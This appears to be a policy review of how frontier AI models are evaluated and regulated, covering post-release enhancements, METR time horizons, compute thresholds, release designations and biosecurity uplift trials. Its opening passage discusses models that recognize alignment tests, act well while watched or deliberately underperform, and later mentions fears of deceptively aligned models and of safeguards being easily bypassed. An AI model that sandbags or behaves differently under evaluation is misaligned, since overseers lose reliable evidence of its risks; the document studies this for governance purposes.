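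A model's ability to recognize tests weakens alignment evaluations more than capability evaluations. An unsafe model that recognizes an alignment test might behave as well as a safe one would. Recognizing a capability test does little harm if the model still performs as well as it can, but a low score would be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed. Recognition can also raise a score if the model uses information about the test to cheat.

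Shevlane and colleagues' rule of judging how dangerous a model is by its abilities, however well it behaves, therefore still makes sense. But if a developer wants to release a model classed as highly dangerous under the rule, the case for release depends heavily on alignment evaluations, which are the tests most affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

### Improvements after release

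Anderljung and colleagues warned about post-deployment enhancements but did not estimate how much difference they make. Five months later, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated this for a larger group of techniques.

They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. Toolformer, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters and could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, math and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

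| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Running copies of the model as an agent with a memory | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning it to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
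| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and having a trained checker pick the best | More than 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000. Many more people could therefore afford to improve such a model than to build one, which only a few companies could do.

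The individual estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers, which often gave them only a lower limit. Many of the gains were also narrow. Access to a calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but may not make it better at chemistry. Developers apply many of these techniques before release, so a good evaluation will already include them, but a gate can miss techniques that people discover or apply afterward. Even so, the estimates make it plausible that a model slightly below a danger threshold could cross it cheaply within months.

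Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures before a model reached the level they considered hazardous. This is a sensible precaution, but someone has to decide how large the buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues could not say how much several techniques would achieve together, or how the gains would change as models grew.

### Does repeated testing solve the problem?

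Because of this uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers keep testing models after release. Developers would repeat a light risk assessment about every three months, watch how customers built on their models, and read the latest research on enhancements. They would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. If tests before release found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, developers would monitor the model particularly carefully for a period such as 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared in that time, they could potentially class the model as posing no severe risk.

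Monitoring a model after release works well for improvements that spread gradually among the customers of an online service. When users discover a better prompting technique, the developer can repeat its tests with that technique and tighten the safeguards. Real use also produces far more conversations than a laboratory could. But very few of them are attempts to build a weapon, and the people who make those attempts have good reason to hide them. A year without clear evidence of danger is therefore less reassuring than it might seem from the number of conversations.

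Monitoring also finds a dangerous capability only after people have had access to it. A company might accept that for fraud, where losses build up and it can intervene, but with an engineered pathogen, one success could cause unacceptable harm. Each new round of tests has the same weaknesses as the last, except where testers have since learned about new techniques or threats.

Repeated assessment is useful only if the developer can act on the result. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this and suggested that developers not publish a model's weights until doing so appeared sufficiently safe. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen. The decision to publish weights therefore relies most on tests before release, even though later monitoring was supposed to back those tests up.

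### The hazards of testing

More thorough tests would make a negative result more convincing, but Shevlane and colleagues warned that testing could itself do harm. If researchers publish a clever way to bring out a dangerous ability, criminals can use it on similar models. Someone could also fine-tune a model on the questions from a dangerous-capability test. Even the results could be hazardous, because news that a model has some ability might encourage others to invest in that ability. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was arguably that it was possible.

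Testers might create a more dangerous model to study it. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished between fine-tuning an existing model with a standard method and inventing a new way to make one dangerous. They compared inventing new methods to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, and thought it might need very high security. They also urged caution about sharing elicitation methods. Such caution is reasonable, but it makes negative results harder to check, because outsiders can't judge how hard the testers tried without knowing what they did.

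Sharing results could also make competition between developers more dangerous. A company that sees a rival's test scores before release might learn about a coming product and rush out its own, or find that it is behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes certain thresholds, which could be set high. Rivals would then learn little about a model that came close to a threshold without reaching it.

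The tests could also influence which models developers build. Even if nobody trains a model on the test questions, developers who abandon training methods when the resulting models fail will end up with methods that produce passing models. Some of those models may be safer, but Shevlane and colleagues feared that over the long run this pressure could also favor methods that produce deceptively aligned models.

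### Tests that models outgrow

The most convincing negative results of 2023 came from tests that used tasks easier than the dangerous activity itself, such as METR's replication tasks. METR's agents were so far from succeeding that better elicitation would probably not have changed its conclusion. Once a model passes the easy tests, this argument no longer applies, and testers need harder tests.

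In 2026, METR's time-horizon tests began to reach the limit of what they could measure. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the collection had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra described the test as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

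The lower end of that interval is enough to show that the model was very capable. Showing that a model is not too capable requires the upper end, which was 66 hours, more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR pays skilled people to attempt them for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

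METR added harder tasks later in the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR estimated that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so the new tasks may not stay hard enough for long.

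Work that requires judgment is even harder to measure, because no program can score it automatically. Newsroom America reported that in one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings suggest real weaknesses in the models METR tested, though better prompting or different graders might have changed the results.

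Researchers can measure the overall trend in model capabilities more reliably than the ability of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, its estimate of a model's time horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that models are improving quickly without knowing how capable a particular model is, which a regulator would need to know before allowing its release.

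## Can dangerous models be identified before they are trained?

Regulators can test a model before deciding whether to allow its release, but a license to develop a model would have to apply before the model existed. Test results could not determine who needs a license, so the rules would have to rely on what a developer knows when it plans a training run, such as how much data and computing power it will use.

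Anderljung and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. They wanted developers to know in advance whether the rules would apply to a planned model. They also wanted the rules to cover a model only if there was good reason to think it could be dangerous. These aims conflict because the best evidence of danger comes from the finished model. The authors admit that there was "no rigorous method" for reliably telling in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. They describe several options without recommending any.

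Someone would also have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to regulate. An expert regulator could keep a list and revise it, but the authors feared that the list might be too rigid for such a fast-moving field, or that officials would keep extending it until it overburdened developers. A legislature could limit that expansion by naming the factors officials must consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm a model would add, but these would be difficult and contentious to estimate. Even with a perfect list, a developer would still have to predict before training whether a model will have the listed capabilities.

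### Counting operations

The simplest option is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer can estimate this figure from its plans. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

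6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (17 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

That is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the rules would not apply, although the two models would probably have almost the same abilities.

Anderljung and colleagues liked a compute threshold because it is simple and objective, and because developers already plan their compute carefully for technical and financial reasons. At the prices of the time, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have cost about $100 million or more, so a developer above that threshold could probably afford to comply. The paper also suggested a blanket exemption for models under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so that academics and small companies would be certain that the rules did not apply to them.

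The main drawback of a compute threshold is that algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. After two years, a capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer could then build the kind of model the rule was meant to cover without being subject to it.

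The authors suggested that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula based on new models' benchmark scores, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. At the illustrative rate, the threshold would have to drop to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after two years. But that much compute would cost only about $12.5 million even if prices stayed the same, so it would be harder to argue that everyone above the threshold can afford to comply. The formula would also need benchmarks that do not quickly become too easy for new models.

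A fixed threshold also leaves a gap because one developer could publish a model trained with slightly less compute than the limit, and another could train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, which would mean starting at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

### Comparing a new model with earlier ones

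Regulators could instead start from the most capable models that testers have shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Any planned model that seemed likely to perform worse than these would be exempt. The rules would adapt quickly to new evidence and cover fewer models as regulators learned which ones were safe.

Predicting which of two models will perform better is difficult. A planned model might use less compute and data than an earlier one but have a more efficient algorithm. A regulator would have to distinguish trivial changes from risky ones, using information that could be hard to interpret and that companies might consider highly sensitive.

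This option also depends on tests having found no dangerous capability in the reference model. If testers missed one, regulators would wrongly exempt other models that share it. The reference point can also stop rising when newer models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, so regulators could not use it as an example of a model without that capability.

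Anderljung and colleagues used a similar comparison in their suggested safety standards. Developers would avoid large jumps in capability. A standard could define such a jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. Small steps would make forecasting easier because each new model would be fairly similar to one developers had already studied.

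Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development without reference to danger, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already deployed. A regulator could apply this definition without first estimating how dangerous a model might be. But once one company had deployed a model, a rival could train another with the same amount of compute without falling under the definition, even if both models were dangerous.

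### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

A developer who could forecast a model's abilities from smaller models would have much less need for these rough substitutes. One part of the forecast, the model's error on its training task, is fairly reliable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", formulas that relate this error to the compute, data and parameters used. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their errors and estimate the error of a much larger one.

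However, that error is of little use for predicting performance on individual tasks. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although some of these declines reversed in even larger models. Abilities that improve suddenly, such as unscrambling words, are called "emergent". If a dangerous ability is emergent, tests on small models may give no warning of it.

Anderljung and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that emergence is a "mirage" caused by how researchers score models. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The model's accuracy at each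 step may have improved smoothly, but someone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no improvement and then a sudden rise. A score that gives partial credit would have shown the improvement much earlier.

Anderljung and colleagues were not fully persuaded. They replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matter. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, for example. They also pointed out that nobody may know in advance which partial score will predict success. A model's wrong answer to a math problem could be "nearly right" because the number is close, or because the model made only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. These two ways of scoring could lead to different forecasts.

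The critics' argument gives developers a reason to measure each step of a dangerous task instead of waiting for a model to complete it. But the forecast would have to be very accurate. In the ten-step example, a developer who predicts 90% accuracy per step expects the model to succeed 35% of the time. If the true accuracy per step is 95%, the model succeeds 60% of the time. Real tasks are harder to forecast, because their steps differ in difficulty and a model may find a way to skip some of them. So even if no ability truly appears suddenly, a forecast from small models would be a weak basis for granting or refusing a license.

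### What lawmakers chose

Laws most often define frontier models by compute, according to the think tank Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Rescinded by President Trump |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and others that the European Commission designates | In force |
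| California SB 1047, 2024 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that cost at least $100 million in compute | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Enacted |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models designated after classified tests of cyber capability | Voluntary |

President Biden's order came three months after Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example of a threshold. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers above the threshold had to notify the government before training and share the results of safety tests. De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that a bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence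 Act of 2026, has the same threshold.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and less rigid. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model that crosses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Developers may contest the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data. It can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, although a developer below the threshold can be less sure that it is exempt. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

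EU lawmakers expected developers to know early whether a model would cross the Act's threshold. A recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for developers to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it. They may learn this well before training ends.

California's SB 53 applies from the start of training to anyone who intends to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria are similar to the qualities Anderljung and colleagues wanted in a definition.

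Regular updates matter because a threshold can be wrong in both directions at once. In comments on a draft report for California, the legal research group LawAI noted that some models above the threshold may turn out to be harmless, while better algorithms and new techniques make some models below it dangerous.

### Compute spent after pretraining

A threshold on training compute works best if training compute largely determines what a model can do. In 2023 this was roughly true. Developers used about 99% of a model's training compute for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They used the rest to adjust its behavior.

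*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that this began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It did much better than other leading models at math and programming, and better still when it had more time to reason. That extra reasoning uses computing power each time somebody asks a question, and a threshold on training compute does not count that computing power.

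OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at math and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They cite a Microsoft paper that suggests it had about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that this could be wrong. A model of that size would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in pretraining only with about 167 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as in the trillion-parameter example above. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in math and programming.

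By mid-2025, observers estimated that work after pretraining took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to rise. Whether a law counts this work can decide whether it covers a model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If pretraining takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so SB 53 would cover the model. If later training made up only 1%, the total would fall below the threshold.

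Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the compute developers use to generate training data with existing models, run failed experiments, and repeat parts of a training run. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all the compute used to run it might count as training. Legislators could answer each question, but different states might choose different answers, and developers would have a reason to arrange their work to keep the total just below the limit.

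A compute threshold can still identify most of the largest projects before training begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever thresholds lawmakers had set by 2025. A threshold is much less reliable as evidence that a smaller model is safe, partly because cheap techniques can improve a model more than using five times the training compute would, as Davidson and colleagues found. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and wants regulators to combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

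### Testing capability directly

President Trump's order of June 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities rather than by compute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop classified tests of these capabilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models qualify. A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore qualify even if a much larger one did not.

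But officials need a model to test, so a developer can ask them to assess one that is still in training, though not one that exists only as a plan. This matters less for the order than it would for a development license, since the order mainly concerns access to models shortly before release and rules out mandatory licensing. The designation also depends only on cyber capabilities, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

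Developers cannot easily predict the result of testing under the White House framework, because the criteria are secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the White House finalized the framework in August but by mid-October had not published it or explained which models it covered. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts US models with openly available weights. If so, it leaves out the models that nobody can recall after release. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors.

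De Mooy argues that the government could publish a rough screen and keep its detailed tests secret. US export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or hardware performance that made a product subject to the rules, but kept its assessment methods classified.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned a year earlier that rules that take effect only when a model shows dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. The public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Government testing reduces this problem only if developers submit their models.

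### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that build the most powerful models. As an example, they suggested covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company would know from its budget whether it was covered before it designed a particular model, and nobody would have to forecast what the model could do.

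Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI regulation to bank regulation. Drug regulators can focus on individual products because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought AI developers were more like banks than drug makers, since their systems change constantly and some dangers come from the company's conduct. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Rules that apply only to models above a threshold could miss both problems.

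Regulating companies rather than models also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as new. A covered developer could report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in its models, and sooner if it made an especially risky decision. Legislators would probably need to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

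A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labor law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. Less than three months later, California's lawmakers took a similar precaution when they passed SB 53, whose $500 million revenue test counts a developer together with its affiliates. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold to decide who is a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that combining the two approaches in this way might be a sensible intermediate step.

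Ball and Ramakrishnan found it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. At 2023 prices, a company could have bought 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute for about $100 million, far below their $1 billion limit, and better algorithms would reduce the cost further. They argued that the leading companies would still need special rules, but admitted that they had no very good answer for models behind the frontier. California's legislature left the same gap, and acknowledged in SB 53 that it might need another law if smaller companies' models became dangerous.

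## How would test results have decided whether a model could be released?

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to follow a standard protocol that matches each risk assessment to a set of release rules. Their illustrative version has four designations. They expected a working version to need more detail, including fair procedures for classifying a model and reclassifying it later.

| Designation | What the assessment found | Rule for release | Example in the paper |
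|---|---|---|---|
| No severe risks | Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even if people substantially enhance the model | No extra restrictions, though other AI laws still apply | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
| No severe risks discovered, but significant uncertainty | The tests found nothing severe but were inconclusive | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas |
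| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Certain uses would seriously threaten public safety | Release with safeguards, such as customer checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses | An assistant that can help design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them |
| Severe risks | The developer cannot reduce the danger with enough confidence | Do not release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself |

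Few advanced models could earn the most lenient designation, because the developer would have to show that severe harm was extremely unlikely even after substantial enhancements, and tests that fail to find a danger are weak evidence of that. A capable new model would more often start under "significant uncertainty" and reach the lenient designation only after the monitoring period.

Whether a developer may release a dangerous model depends on its safeguards as well as the model, so two companies with equally capable models could get different answers if one had better protection against misuse. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test their safeguards rigorously and to withhold a model if they could not reduce severe risks with "sufficiently high confidence", but they did not say how much confidence was sufficient.

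The rule for severe risks includes security and possible deletion because a model that the developer withholds still exists. Researchers who wanted to keep such a model to study it would have to work closely with independent safety experts, and might need a regulator's approval for each experiment.

### The vaccine assistant, step by step

In the paper, the vaccine assistant is an example of release with safeguards, but its designation would depend on what happened at each stage.

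The developer would first test the model for both the helpful and the harmful ability. The two probably draw on much of the same knowledge, because vaccine designers want to know how a pathogen might change, so the developer might be unable to remove one without damaging the other. If the testers missed the harmful ability, the assistant could go on sale with monitoring alone, or with no special restrictions.

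If testers found a potentially dangerous capability, they would ask how much it added to what a user could already do with published research and existing software. If it added little, it would not count as dangerous under the paper's definition. If it added a lot, the developer would need to show that the model also had safe uses, such as vaccine design, and could then propose a restricted release.

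The developer might accept only customers whose identity it had checked, such as established vaccine laboratories. It could also block fine-tuning to keep anyone from strengthening the dangerous ability, forbid the harmful predictions, and watch for attempts to get them. Testers would then try to defeat these safeguards. If they kept succeeding, the model would move to "severe risks" and the developer would have to hold it back. Even safeguards that survived the tests would have gaps. Checking a laboratory's identity, for example, reveals little about what one of its employees intends.

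The light risk assessments after release would take place about every three months and before any large update, and would cover reported incidents and new enhancement techniques. Outside experts would need a quick way to check an update before it went live. Anderljung and colleagues did not define "large", but Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring an update's size by the extra training as a percentage of the original training, or by the model's improvement on important benchmarks.

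If a reassessment changed the model's designation, the rules would change too. A new way around the safeguards could lead to tighter limits or withdrawal of the model, while better defenses against pandemics could justify looser limits.

Withdrawing the assistant could itself cause harm if vaccine makers had come to rely on it during an outbreak. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues advised against uses where sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless robust measures were in place to prevent the harm. This is a substantial restriction, because people tend to depend most on the tools they find most useful.

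### Stopping a model during training

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to act on test results before the release decision. They called avoiding the training of dangerous models the "first line of defence". If results were concerning enough, a developer would delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

Pausing a training run is expensive because the developer has reserved a great deal of computing power for it. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies to have other useful projects ready for the idle machines. They also warned against firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model would be released. A company that faces a deadline and is paying for idle hardware has a strong reason to treat an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

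But they did not define levels of risk or say which results would be concerning enough to stop a training run. They wrote that risk assessments could "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, release and security, which leaves open whether a company could continue after a bad result. An outsider could more easily check whether a company had followed the four designations, although these mostly apply once the model exists.

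Anderljung and colleagues wrote that future standards might allow training to start only after certain safety and security milestones had been met. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators could keep a list of high-risk or banned training methods and update it when a developer reported a worrying result. If it turned out that a model could have been recognized as unsafe before its release, an outside auditor could examine how the company had decided to release it.

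### What the surveyed experts agreed to

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that companies building AGI should take extensive measures to assess risks before deploying powerful models. According to Anderljung and colleagues, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

To choose whom to survey, Schuett and colleagues first picked sectors (AI companies, academia, civil society and a mixed group that included government), then organizations within each sector, then experts within each organization. They also added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise partly by people's publications and jobs. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 (55.4%) replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies.

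The survey is good evidence that many people working on AI safety and governance supported assessments before release, including people whose employers would have to carry them out. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, 50 of the 92 people asked (54%) would still have supported them.

The survey cannot show what share of all AI researchers held these views, because Schuett and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they knew, and suggested that later surveys include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

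The respondents were also not independent of the other core papers. Of the 33 who allowed the team to publish their names, 11 had co-written "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", *Frontier AI Regulation* or both, including Toby Shevlane and Joslyn Barnhart. *Frontier AI Regulation* cited the survey in support of its proposed standards, and at least seven of its authors were among the respondents.

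The wording also made agreement easier. People can agree that a company should pause over "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities without agreeing on which capabilities those are. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract statements had won more agreement than detailed ones would have. Support was weaker for a more direct restriction on releases, which was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. It averaged 0.6 on the scale from −2 to 2, and 16.2% of those who answered disagreed, the highest share for any statement. Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless proposed a similar standard.

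Respondents from AI companies gave pausing an average rating of 1.4, and the others gave it 1.9. With so few respondents, the difference could be due to chance. Schuett and colleagues noted that it was still unclear what exactly a company should do after finding a dangerous capability, and whether rival companies could coordinate a pause.

### Can a score be turned into a level of risk?

To use the four designations, someone has to translate a test score into a level of danger. The score describes the model, but the danger also depends on who uses it, what they could do without it, and how well others can defend themselves. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that understanding capabilities "is not enough" and that regulators must keep studying how those capabilities interact with institutions and incentives.

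A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose ten groups a year try to carry out an attack, and a test shows that a model doubles their chance of success. If each group would otherwise succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the model adds one successful attack per century. If each would otherwise succeed once in ten attempts, it adds one a year. The test result is the same in both cases, but the marginal risk differs by a factor of 100. This calculation assumes that the model doesn't lead more groups to try.

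Regulators would have to decide whether "without the model" means without any AI or only without this particular model. If they include rival models in the baseline, each new release may look harmless while the total danger grows. Five successive models that each raise the chance of success by 20% would together make it about two and a half times as high (1.2<sup>5</sup> is 2.49). If regulators compare every model with a world without AI, they might block a model that adds nothing to what its competitors already offer.

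Whether a model is safe enough to release can also change while the model stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues expected some models to become less risky as society's defenses improved, and thought safe models could help with those defenses. A model that finds software vulnerabilities, for example, might do more good than harm only if defenders can fix them before attackers use them. Anderljung and colleagues also said that release decisions should consider a model's benefits, which dangerous-capability tests don't measure.

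### Trials of whether models help novices

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their work did not know which group they were in.

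Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This does not show that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

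Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so that range implies a rate between 4.6% and 15.5% for people with models. A regulator could not tell from this whether the models had hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

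The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image to them, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

A second study found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one condition and usually did a single task. With models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

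On four of the eight sets of problems, the team could compare the novices with experts who had used the internet but no models. The novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model could replace an expert. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people more skilled at prompting could have gained more.

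Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This finding is relevant to the rule that a developer may release a dangerous model if its safeguards are reliable. But it relies on participants' own reports, and most of the problems were test questions rather than requests for help with an attack.

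*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, since novices may struggle to learn manual skills from text. But the studies also differed in their participants, scoring and time limits, which may explain part of the gap.

The two results could place a model under different designations among the four, and so under different rules. Its fourfold higher accuracy on sensitive problems suggests that it needs safeguards, but the laboratory trial might place it under "significant uncertainty". To choose between these designations, a regulator would have to know whether a would-be attacker lacks knowledge or practical skill.

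Laboratory trials are also slow compared with model development. Hong and colleagues ran one for eight weeks, during which the companies released two new models, and published the results six months later. A developer that repeated such a trial for every three-month reassessment would spend most of its time running trials.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A general measure of ability would be quicker, and a regulator might use one to decide which models need closer attention. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, the top two models on it were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

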